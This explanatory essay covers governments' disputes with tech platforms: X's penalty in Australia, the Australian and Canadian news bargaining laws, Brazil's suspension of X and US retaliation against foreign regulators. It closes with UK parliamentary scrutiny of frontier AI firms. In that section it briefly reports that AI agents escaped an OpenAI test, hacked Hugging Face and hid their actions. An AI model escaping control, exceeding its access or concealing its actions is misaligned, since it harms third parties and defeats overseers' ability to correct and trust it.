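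X then admitted the breach, and on 21 May 2026 the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay a penalty of A$650,000, which both sides had agreed on (*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, 2026). X also had to pay A$100,000 in costs. Justice Wheelahan said a sum near the maximum was appropriate so that the penalty was "not simply a cost of doing business". It is doubtful that A$650,000, more than three years after the notice, would deter a company of X's size. But the judge had little room to go higher, and only Australia's Parliament could raise the limit.

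The Southport inquiry also had trouble getting information from X. In September 2025 it used its legal powers to demand "any information" X held in connection with Rudakubana's email addresses, phone numbers and username. When the inquiry followed up in October, X replied that it was preserving some data until it received a valid notice, and that nobody had originally asked for the year of birth on the account. In the endnotes to its *Phase 1 report volume 1*, the inquiry rejects the point about the year of birth because its first notice was so broad.

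The inquiry's chairman signed another notice on the morning that X's witness gave evidence. The inquiry's lawyer asked the witness why she could not provide the information, and she said she did not know who at X had received the notice, or when. The inquiry concluded that X had not shown "the same ready willingness to co-operate" as almost all the other organisations involved.

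## What happens when a firm threatens to leave a country?

Members of the International Grand Committee worried in 2019 that platforms might leave countries whose rules were unusual. Less than two years later, Facebook blocked news in Australia, and in 2023 its parent company, Meta, did the same in Canada. Both were market withdrawals, in which a firm removes a service or feature from one country in response to that country's rules. In Brazil in 2024, a judge, rather than the company, cut off access to X, and X then accepted his terms.

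### Australia's news payment law

In 2020 the Australian government drafted a law to make Google and Facebook pay news publishers. Under its News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code, the treasurer could "designate" a platform, which would then have to negotiate with publishers. If they could not agree, they would go to final-offer arbitration, in which each side proposes a sum and an arbitrator chooses one of the two.

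Google threatened to shut down its search engine in Australia (Fortune, 2021), but it signed deals with publishers instead. Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February 2021, Australian time. People in Australia could no longer see or share news on Facebook, and people elsewhere could no longer share links from Australian publishers.

Facebook's regional head gave two main reasons in *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia* (Easton, 2021). He said that news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds and that the company's gain from it was "minimal". He also objected that the law "sets a precedent where the government decides" who makes deals and, ultimately, how much they pay. He argued that Google was in a different position because news was bound up with its search engine.

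The block also removed a lot of non-news content. Community support groups, emergency services and charities lost content, according to Amnesty International USA's *Facebook Blocks Australian News Sites From Being Shared on its Platform* (2021). Opposition politicians complained that the block hit small and regional publishers hardest (Rowland and Chalmers, *Greater Certainty In The News Media Bargaining Code*, 2021). Canadian MP Anthony Housefather later cited whistle-blowers' documents, reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, as evidence that Facebook had deliberately blocked too much. Meta's Rachel Curran blamed "technical errors".

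Less than a week after the block began, Facebook agreed to restore news in return for four amendments, which the Australian Treasury set out in *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021). Before designating a platform, the treasurer would have to consider the deals it had already made and give it a month's notice. Up to two months of mediation would come before any arbitration. A platform could pay publishers different amounts in the normal course of business without breaking the code's rule against discrimination. The Senate passed the amended code the day after the agreement, according to SBS's *Landmark media bargaining code passes the Senate following new Facebook deal* (2021).

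The treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, stressed that the code was still mandatory and included arbitration. When a journalist suggested that neither platform would ever have to comply, he replied that Australia had been "a proxy battle for the world", according to the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021). The prediction still held for Meta in May 2023, when the company said the treasurer had not designated it.

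But the firms did pay. A government review in 2022 counted more than 30 deals, 13 of them Meta's, and concluded that the firms were highly unlikely to have made them without the code. Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) cites reports that the deals were worth A$200–250 million a year, including about A$70 million from Meta, but confidentiality clauses prevent anyone from verifying this. Meta had avoided arbitration over the price, and its payments lasted only as long as its contracts. In 2024 it announced that it would not renew them, while Google renewed many of its own, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*.

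### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's bill, C-18, also required large platforms to bargain with news organisations. Meta said it would remove news if the bill passed. In March 2023 the House of Commons heritage committee voted to summon Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs. The motion described its subject as tech giants' "use of intimidation and subversion tactics to evade regulation".

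Meta pointed out that a Canadian summons had no effect on a foreigner, but offered to send Clegg voluntarily if the committee invited him in a more cooperative spirit. He accepted an invitation to discuss how technology companies were reacting to the bill. On 4 May the committee's clerk sent a notice that used the motion's wording as the meeting's title, and Clegg withdrew the next day. Two other Meta representatives attended on 8 May, according to the Canadian House of Commons transcript.

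Clegg had some reason to object to a title that assumed Meta was guilty, but the motion had been public since March. Housefather said he was "aghast" that the company wanted to dictate what the committee called its meetings. The members summoned Clegg again, for 15 May, under a milder title. They also complained that Meta had answered an order for internal documents with generic material that was already public.

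Kevin Chan, one of the two Meta representatives, read out Clegg's prepared statement, which said that links to news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds and that the bill would make Canada "the first democracy to put a price on free links". The law professor Geist (2023) recalled in *The Lose-Lose-Lose-Lose Bill C-18 Outcome* that supporters of the bill had assured the government that the platforms were bluffing. The bill became law in June, and Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram on 1 August (Fortune, 2023). Nieman Lab (2023) noted that Australia had backed down when Facebook blocked news there in 2021 and that Canada now faced the same decision.

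Canada didn't back down over Meta, but it reached terms with Google. Google had objected to "uncapped financial liability", according to Radio World, and had threatened to remove links to Canadian news from its search results. On 29 November 2023 the government announced that Google would instead pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, to one organisation that would share it among news outlets. The government had earlier estimated that its draft regulations would cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million. In October 2024 the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, exempted Google from bargaining under the act for five years.

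Meta was still blocking news in Canada in November 2026, more than three years after the block began, although Canada and Meta were in preliminary talks (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*). Curran, Meta's policy director in Canada, hoped to restore news by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, saw no way Meta would restore news if it had to pay for links.

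The government's commitment to the Online News Act seems to have weakened. The culture minister, Marc Miller, said that the act and a related law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would" (howardalaw, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, 2026). He called any talks with Meta confidential (Global News, *Talks with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal, Miller says*, 2026). The trade union Unifor protested over reports that the government had nearly agreed to exempt Meta before trade talks with the United States broke down in August (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026). Public money is already replacing some of what the government had wanted platforms to pay. Geist counted about C$1.5 billion for culture and news in the latest federal budget (*From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, 2026).

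### Brazil's suspension of X

X's dispute in Brazil was about obeying court orders. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of the Supreme Federal Court, had ordered the company to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking Brazil's democratic institutions. X defied some of the orders. On 17 August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened its legal representative with arrest. The service stayed available to Brazilian users, but X no longer had anyone in the country whom the court could hold responsible.

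Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. When it did not, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block the platform, and a five-judge panel unanimously upheld the order. He also threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. To collect X's unpaid fines, he froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls.

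Within weeks, X blocked the accounts and named a representative. Its fines came to R$28.6 million (about US$5 million), including money the court had already taken from X and Starlink. Moraes let the platform return on 8 October, after 39 days, and it seems to have remained available since.

Brazil made X obey by blocking the service and seizing money, both of which it could do within its own borders. The method was harsh. It cut off some 20 million users, most of whom had done nothing wrong, and made one company pay another's fines. A government that wanted to silence its critics could use the same tools.

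### A simple bargaining model

A firm deciding whether to leave a country can weigh its profit there (P) against two costs. One is the direct cost of obeying the rule there (D). The other is the precedent cost (R), which is what the firm expects to lose if other countries copy the rule. The firm stays if P is greater than D + R.

Suppose the profit is 10, the direct cost 4 and the precedent cost 9. Obeying costs 13 in total, more than the profit, so the firm leaves. It would have stayed if it faced only the direct cost.

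Suppose five such countries adopt the rule together, and the firm must obey in all of them or leave all of them. Its total profit is 50 and its total direct costs are 20. If it counts the precedent cost of 9 only once, obeying costs 29, so it stays. Two countries would be enough, because the firm's profit from them would be 20 and its cost of obeying would be 17. In general, n countries can keep the firm if n × (P − D) is greater than R.

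Counting the precedent cost only once is a strong assumption, since five countries may set a more persuasive example than one. But part of the original 9 may have been the cost of the five countries copying one another, which the direct costs now include. In the illustration, the firm would leave all five only if the precedent cost exceeded 30.

Nobody outside the firms knows the real amounts, so the cases can test the model only roughly.

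| Firm and country | What it would lose by withdrawing | What obeying would cost | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | News, which it called a minimal gain | A price an arbitrator could set, plus the precedent | Blocked news for just over a week, then paid about A$70 million a year under its own deals |
| Google, Australia, 2021 | Its search business there | The same | Stayed and signed deals |
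| Meta, Canada, 2023 | News only | About C$62 million a year, plus the precedent | Blocked news, and was still doing so in November 2026 |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | News in its search results | About C$172 million a year, with no cap, plus the precedent | Stayed for C$100 million a year |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Its whole service there | R$28.6 million in fines, a local representative and blocked accounts | Obeyed after 39 days offline |

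The concern about precedent was well founded, since Canada's bill followed the Australian code and New Zealand's government has proposed a similar law, the *Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2026), which had not passed by August 2026. The Australian amendments also fit the model, because they let Facebook pay for news without accepting an arbitrator's price that other countries could copy.

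X's decision to comply also fits the profit-based model, since staying out of Brazil meant losing all its business there, including users who were moving to rivals such as Bluesky. But the model cannot explain why Musk, who had presented the dispute as a fight for free speech, held out for as long as he did. The prediction about joint action is still largely untested, because Australia, Canada and Brazil each acted alone.

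### Dropping a feature instead of leaving

Meta never left Canada, so the model fits its conduct there only if P is the profit from news. Meta kept selling advertising to an audience that Chan put at 24 million Canadians.

At the May 2023 hearing, the MP Martin Champoux tried to estimate what news was worth to Meta. He took 3% of a quarterly revenue of $30 billion, more than twice the North American figure Meta had given, and got $900 million. Chan replied that a type of content's share of the feed is not its share of revenue. He was right about the method, because the value of news to Meta depends on how much advertising it would lose without news. Chan called news "highly substitutable", meaning that people would look at something else instead.

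This is a serious problem for joint action. If news brings in only 1 of the firm's 10 in profit per country, five countries can threaten a loss of only 5, while obeying them still costs the firm 29. Adding more countries doesn't help, since each one adds 1 to the profit at stake and 4 to the cost. The EU faced this problem in 2025, when Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in all 27 member states rather than comply with a new transparency regulation.

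Australia responded by charging platforms whether or not they carry news. On 20 August 2026 its parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, which the Australian Government said would fix the loophole that let platforms avoid its news bargaining code by withdrawing news. The charge is 2.75% of Australian digital advertising revenue for social media and search companies with more than A$250 million a year in such revenue, according to the law firm JWS (2026). It is likely to cover Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, and could raise about A$300 million a year (Maguire, 2026, *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news*).

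Platforms can still avoid the charge by paying for news. A platform needs deals with at least eight news groups, and each dollar it spends takes A$1.50 off the charge, or A$2 if the publisher is small or medium-sized. Deals with any one group can offset at most a quarter of the charge. A company with A$1 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$27.5 million, but could offset all of it with about A$18.3 million in deals with larger publishers.

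A platform that blocked news in Australia would now still owe the charge. To escape it completely without making deals, the platform would have to leave the country or shrink its business below the thresholds, and avoiding a charge of 2.75% of advertising revenue is unlikely to justify either. The CCIA, an American industry lobby, objects in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that a charge on platforms without news has no meaningful link to any benefit they get from it. That is a reasonable criticism of the law as a payment for news, but applying the charge to platforms without news also makes it hard to avoid.

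The Australian Taxation Office says the charge took effect on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year. A week after the vote, UTS (2026) wrote that the platforms had not yet chosen between making deals and paying the charge.

### Private deals

The model also treats the rule as fixed, but firms often threaten to leave in order to change it. Google stayed in Canada, but its payments were capped and were well below the government's original estimate. A firm can therefore gain a good deal from a threat it never carries out.

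A firm facing a coalition can bargain with each government separately. It could offer one government a new data centre, or a quiet payment to local publishers, in return for an exemption. In the illustration, the coalition could survive three such defections, because two countries are enough to keep the firm from leaving. But if the precedent cost were 20 instead of 9, the coalition would need four countries, and a second defection would break it.

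Each government can also expect to benefit if the others hold firm, which makes a private deal more tempting. The reported offer to exempt Meta in Canada shows how a government could make such a deal even when it has no coalition partners. It may give up a platform rule to settle a larger problem, in this case a trade dispute.

### Who bears the cost of a block

A firm may lose very little by blocking news. In August 2023, the tracking firms Similarweb and Data.ai told Reuters that Canadians' use of Facebook had hardly changed since Meta began removing news. Their data covers only the first weeks, but it supports Chan's claim that people would look at something else.

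News outlets lost much more. *Old News, New Reality* (2024), by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, which is run by researchers at McGill University and the University of Toronto, covers the first year. Canadian outlets lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and because they did not recover it on other platforms, their total social media engagement fell by 43%. About 30% of local outlets were no longer active on social media. Canadians were seeing news on Meta's two platforms an estimated 11 million fewer times a day.

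The study measured engagement, which counts likes, comments and shares, so it does not show that Canadians read 43% less news. Some went straight to news websites. Some local outlets may also have stopped posting for other reasons, but the size and timing of the fall in engagement on Meta's platforms leave little doubt that the block caused most of it. Small outlets were especially vulnerable because many had relied on Facebook to reach readers.

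The block was in force later that August when wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife, the capital of the Northwest Territories. Residents could not share links to news about the fires on Facebook, so people posted screenshots of articles instead. Government and emergency pages stayed available, as Curran had promised the committee in May, whereas Facebook's block in Australia had also affected some of those pages.

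The Observatory found that only 22% of Canadians knew about Meta's news block a year after it began. Many people still said they got news from Facebook or Instagram. Users who hadn't noticed the missing news were unlikely to press Meta to restore it or to credit their government for holding out.

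## What happens when the firms' home government takes their side?

Congress can compel testimony from executives whom foreign committees cannot reach, and the US government can punish countries that regulate American firms. Members of the IGC mostly hoped that Congress would help them, but since 2025 the White House and a congressional committee have worked against foreign laws on platforms. Canada was reportedly close to exempting Meta from its news law to help settle a trade dispute with the United States.

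### Canada's digital services tax

In a February 2025 White House memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*, President Donald Trump promised tariffs and other measures against any government whose fines, taxes or rules were "discriminatory, disproportionate" or designed to transfer money from American companies. One target was the digital services tax, which a country charges on the revenue large technology firms earn from its residents. Trump told officials to decide whether to reopen investigations into such taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain, and whether to challenge Canada's.

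In the memorandum, Trump also ordered a review of whether EU or British rules led American companies to moderate content in ways that undermined free speech. He asked for a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that hurt them. A company that disliked a law in Ottawa or Brussels could already sue or threaten to leave, and it could now also ask its own government to retaliate.

Canada announced its digital services tax in 2020 because many large technology firms might otherwise pay no tax on revenue from Canadians. The government would have preferred an international agreement, according to its statement republished by CSCB. The first payments were due on Monday, 30 June 2025. TechRepublic's *Canada Withdraws Digital Services Tax Just Before Implementing* reported that Trump pulled out of trade talks the Friday before and called the tax a "blatant attack" on American technology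 companies.

On the Sunday, the finance minister said in Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) that the government would rescind the tax "in anticipation of" a trade deal. The government halted the collection due the next day and promised a bill to repeal the tax. Canada and the United States agreed to resume talks and aim for a deal by 21 July.

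Canada gave up the tax in return for more talks, with no promise about their outcome. Trade talks between the two countries broke down again in August 2026. The concession may have spared Canada some tariffs in the meantime, but it evidently did not settle the dispute.

### A committee of Congress investigates foreign regulators

In the same month as Trump's memorandum, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X. He wanted their communications with foreign governments about complying with what he called censorship laws and orders, according to the committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025). Microsoft said it would work with the committee in good faith, and Rumble, a video platform, said it looked forward to sharing information, according to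 Business Reporter.

By March 2026 the firms had handed over thousands of internal documents and communications with the European Commission. Jordan then wrote to remind ten companies that the subpoenas covered their dealings with the Commission and EU member states. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) shows that the ten included two AI developers, OpenAI and xAI.

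Unlike the British committee that got Facebook's emails from Ted Kramer, Jordan could order the companies to produce documents, but he used that power mainly to find out what foreign regulators had asked of them. Some of the firms may have welcomed the subpoenas, since a firm that objects to a regulator's request has good reason to show it to a sympathetic committee. Jordan's committee said its subpoenas let companies disclose documents without interference from foreign governments.

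Regulators who work together are limited in what they may share with each other, but those limits do not generally stop a company from giving Congress a letter they sent it. Regulators writing to an American firm now have to consider that their letters may appear in a congressional report.

The committee's staff published two reports on Brazil in April and May 2024, months before the Brazilian court suspended X. Their June 2025 report on an advertising alliance also criticised Australia's online safety regulator, according to Capital Brief's *US report accuses Australia of 'blocking online speech' on X*. A report the following month accused the EU of using its Digital Services Act to compel "global censorship". Members of Congress and the administration can use these reports to argue that the foreign governments should face consequences, although the reports do not bind those governments.

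### The request to Australia's regulator

On 18 November 2025 Jordan asked Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, to give a transcribed interview. She had tried in 2024 to make X hide the Wakeley stabbing video from users worldwide, and he called her a "noted zealot for global takedowns". The interview was voluntary, though some news reports described his letter as a summons. eSafety released the correspondence under freedom of information law in its *Log 194 Document Set* (2026).

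Inman Grant replied on 2 December that she was "not in a position to attend an interview" and gave some information in writing. She rejected the "zealot" label and said Australia's Online Safety Act "does not impinge upon Americans' freedom of speech", according to RNA News' *Australia’s eSafety commissioner rejects US Republican’s assertion*.

Jordan wrote again on 30 December. Inman Grant is a US citizen, and Jordan argued that American courts had found that citizens living abroad could be compelled to testify. He set a new deadline of 13 January and mentioned possible "additional steps". There seems to be no public record of a subpoena or of Inman Grant giving evidence.

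His legal argument was uncertain because it relied on *Blackmer v. United States*, a 1932 Supreme Court case about a US citizen in France who disobeyed a court subpoena. A congressional committee is not a court, and its subpoenas have little reach abroad. Inman Grant might be easier to reach if she visited the United States, as she had in September 2025. Canada's open-ended summons of 2019 had put Mark Zuckerberg in a similar position.

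Jordan's complaint about the Wakeley order was fair, because the order would have limited what Americans could see. But an Australian judge had accepted much the same objection 18 months before Jordan's first letter. Jordan's second letter also complained about Australia's minimum age for social media. The regulator had asked American platforms how they would stop people from using VPNs to get around the age limit. That question concerned users in Australia, so it had much less to do with Americans' speech.

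Jordan also objected to Inman Grant attending a private meeting at Stanford University with officials from the EU and Brazil, among others. The organisers said it was held to discuss how governments were enforcing existing online safety rules. Jordan saw it as collusion to build a "global censorship regime". Regulators' networks exist largely to hold such discussions, so he was effectively treating international cooperation as evidence of wrongdoing.

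### The visa bans

In May 2025 the US State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners who censored Americans. The policy covers people who demand that American platforms adopt global rules on content, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. On 23 December the department used it against five Europeans. They included Thierry Breton, the EU's former commissioner for technology regulation; Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

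The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused "ideologues in Europe" of organising efforts to coerce American platforms, as Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025) reported. The administration relied on a provision about "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", which did not require it to show that anyone had broken a law. In an explanation quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (2025), the administration conceded that the five people's conduct "may have been legal" in their own countries.

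Breton called the ban a "witch hunt" (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*), and HateAid's leaders told the BBC it was "an act of repression" (Sahara Reporters, 2025). The EU, France and Germany also condemned the bans.

Breton had already left the Commission, so the ban did not disrupt a current investigation, but it showed serving officials that they could later be barred from the United States because of their work. If the ban was meant to make European regulators more cautious about American platforms, there was little immediate sign that it worked. Ofcom and the European Commission both opened their investigations into X over Grok's images within five weeks of the ban.

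### The dispute over the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for the largest online platforms. It became the main subject of the trade dispute, although American officials also objected to the EU's content rules.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade for the president, threatened fees or restrictions on European companies that sell services to Americans. It named DHL, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, among others, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The office said it would take a similar approach to other countries that followed an "EU-style strategy", Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported. Facebook had worried in 2021 that other countries would copy Australia's news law, and the US government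 was now threatening to penalize this kind of copying.

Trump lost one of his main tools when the Supreme Court ruled that he could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. His administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2026) explains. Section 301 lets the USTR investigate foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce, and then retaliate. The retaliation could hit European exporters with no direct connection to technology, as the trade specialist Yan Guangpu pointed out in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, an article by 冯 (2026) for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Those exporters then have a reason to lobby their own governments against rules on platforms.

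*The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (ITIF, 2026) quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying in April 2026 that Washington was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the European Commission "really for the first time ever". The dispute still escalated in June, when Trump threatened France with a 100% tariff on its wine over its 3% digital tax, then extended the threat to any country with such a tax. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the wider threat came a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, and that Brussels refused to change course.

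On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It found that Google favoured its own services in search results and restricted app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its app store. Greer replied that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU, which 25 members of the House of Representatives had requested (ITIF, 2026).

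Four months later, that investigation still did not seem to have formally begun. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarised a Politico article of 27 November, listed a US inquiry into "digital discrimination" among those still to come. Meanwhile, in October, Washington repeated that it would not lower its tariffs on EU steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

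### The arguments

The American case is strongest on speech. A platform may find it cheaper to apply one set of content rules everywhere, so a European law can change what Americans read even though they had no vote on it. In a letter to X's chief executive, Jordan quoted a newspaper report that officials and experts hoped the Digital Services Act would have effects far beyond Europe (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). An American legislature has good reason to investigate this, and asking American firms for their correspondence is a sensible way to start.

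The claim of economic discrimination is harder to assess. Digital taxes and the DMA apply mostly to very large companies, many of them American. Trump said such measures discriminated against American technology while giving "a complete pass" to China's largest firms (quoted in ITIF, 2026). The EU rejected the accusation, according to PYMNTS. The DMA does cover ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. A rule based on size will affect American firms most when they are the largest, but legislators can choose a threshold that spares domestic companies.

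Other governments appeal mainly to sovereignty, arguing that a firm serving people in their country should obey its laws and pay tax there, wherever it has its headquarters. This argument is convincing for a tax on local revenue or a safety rule for local users, but much less so for an order to remove a post worldwide. According to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued that the EU and the United States were closer than they looked, partly because American courts do some of the policing there.

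The US government's own methods weaken its objection to foreign rules that have effects outside their own countries. It barred some Europeans from entering the United States over conduct that may have been lawful in Europe, and Representative Jim Jordan sought to question an Australian official about how she enforced Australian law. Any state may decide which foreigners to admit, but the administration was trying to influence how other democracies regulate the internet at home.

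### Which countries gave way

| Place | What Washington objected to | Pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Digital services tax | Trump ended trade talks | Dropped the tax two days later |
| South Korea | Digital rules affecting American firms | Negotiations over a trade deal | Promised not to discriminate against American firms |
| France | Digital services tax | Threat of a 100% tariff on wine | Kept the tax and backed an EU-wide levy |
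| EU | Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act | Visa bans, steel tariffs and threats of more tariffs | Kept both laws and fined Google |
| Britain | Digital services tax and content rules | Review under the 2025 memorandum | Continued to enforce its Online Safety Act |
| Australia | Online safety and other digital rules | Congressional request to its regulator; trade pressure | Passed a new charge on platforms in August 2026 |

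South Korea's promise did not end the pressure. In April 2026 Greer told a House committee that he still hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, 2026). Four months later Australia's parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge that falls mostly on American firms.

Dependence on American trade probably explains much of the difference. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so a breakdown in talks threatened its whole economy. Australia sells far more to China than to the United States. The EU is large enough to retaliate, and its members share the cost of a dispute, although an American tariff on wine would hurt France much more than Finland.

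The outcome also depended on how easily each measure could be withdrawn. Canada had not yet collected its tax, and the government could stop the first payment with an announcement. The DMA was already in force, and repealing it would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Commission can still enforce it less strictly without changing the law, which is why Washington concentrated its demands on enforcement.

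Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, identifies Trump's unsuccessful attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point in European officials' attitudes towards Washington. By late November EU leaders were considering a levy on digital companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million, part of a budget proposal by the European Council's president, António Costa. One diplomat asked, "what do we have to lose?" American threats had less effect once Europeans believed that Washington would cause them trouble whatever they did.

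EU governments were divided over the levy, however. Raw Story reported that Malta opposed it, as did Ireland, the European base of several of the firms, while Sweden objected in principle to new EU-wide taxes and the Netherlands was undecided. Holding its position has also hurt the EU, since the steel tariffs remain. Six cases cannot show how much each factor mattered, especially as the United States was pressing the same governments over other trade issues.

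### Members of Congress who helped foreign colleagues

Members of Congress have not always sided against foreign regulators. David Cicilline joined the IGC in Dublin in 2019, and Adam Schiff spoke at the forum with its members in 2020. In November 2026, Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal urged Europeans to keep regulating large technology firms.

Such allies can share evidence and advice, but they usually need a majority to issue a subpoena. Jordan was the only person to sign the two letters to Inman Grant, and he sent copies to Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat. House committee chairs come from the majority party, so the Republicans' defeat in the November 2026 midterm elections could change how the committee uses its powers when the new Congress meets in January. A Democratic chair could question the firms about matters that concern foreign legislatures, but could not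 stop the president from imposing tariffs or visa bans.

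## What can individual legislatures now demand of frontier AI developers?

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evidence to a committee of the British House of Commons. The committee had published its invitations three weeks earlier and did not need to issue a summons. These companies seem easier to bring to a hearing than Facebook's leaders were in 2018. But a legislature that wants their internal documents, or independent testing of a model before its release, still depends on their goodwill unless it has passed a law requiring them to cooperate.

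### The British hearing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had spent part of 2026 studying AI's effect on work. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from an OpenAI test. They hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and concealed what they had done, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about the escape.

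Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, also pressed the minister on regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He denied sending his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*.

Byrne wrote to the four companies, asking each to confirm by 29 September that a suitable representative would attend. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) names the people he wrote to. The witness list in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) shows whom the companies chose.

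| Company | Whom Byrne wrote to | Listed witness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon, policy chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Tom Duff Gordon |
| Anthropic | Pip White, head of UK and Ireland | Lord Booth-Smith, head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Owen Larter, senior director |
| Meta | Derya Matras, vice president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Rob Sherman, vice president for global policy |

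Only Google DeepMind clearly sent someone more junior than the person invited. Byrne had not asked for any chief executive, although a British summons could have reached Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in London, where the company has its headquarters. Anthropic's witness sits in the House of Lords, as did Richard Allan, Facebook's witness at the IGC's London hearing.

The committee planned to ask whether companies should decide if a model was powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. It also planned to ask whether companies accepted mandatory reporting of serious incidents. The UK Parliament's examples of such incidents included deceptive behaviour by a model, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control was failing. The committee also planned to ask what would make a company stop developing a model,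 and whether a regulator should be able to block a release.

Former employees spoke first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words" in public and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance at the company to calling its technology "dangerous", but he had left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed since (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*).

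The committee put this evidence to the companies' representatives immediately afterwards. This order was better than the one used in London in 2018, when Ashkan Soltani contradicted Allan's account of Facebook's privacy controls only after Allan had finished testifying. A company witness can still say that a former employee's information is out of date, but committee members can then ask follow-up questions.

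The clearest public result was that the companies disagreed. Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). He also said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. The announcement mentions no new commitment from any of the four companies on testing or incident reporting.

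The word "disarray" comes from a chair who wants new rules, but disagreement among the companies could help him. In Ottawa in 2019, Damian Collins challenged Facebook's decision to leave up a doctored video by pointing out that YouTube had removed it. A committee can similarly challenge an AI developer that calls a duty unworkable if another developer has accepted it.

The committee has also kept its inquiry open with no end date. It plans to track commitments and return to questions that companies have not answered. Nobody was responsible for this follow-up after an IGC session, because a different committee in another country hosted the next one.

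### What British law does not require

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. The committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, several of which match the questions it had planned to ask the companies.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models before and after their release. It relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily and has no power to regulate them. The committee pointed out that this doesn't guarantee that AISI will get access to a new model or that a company will disclose an incident. It also means nobody can insist on action if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

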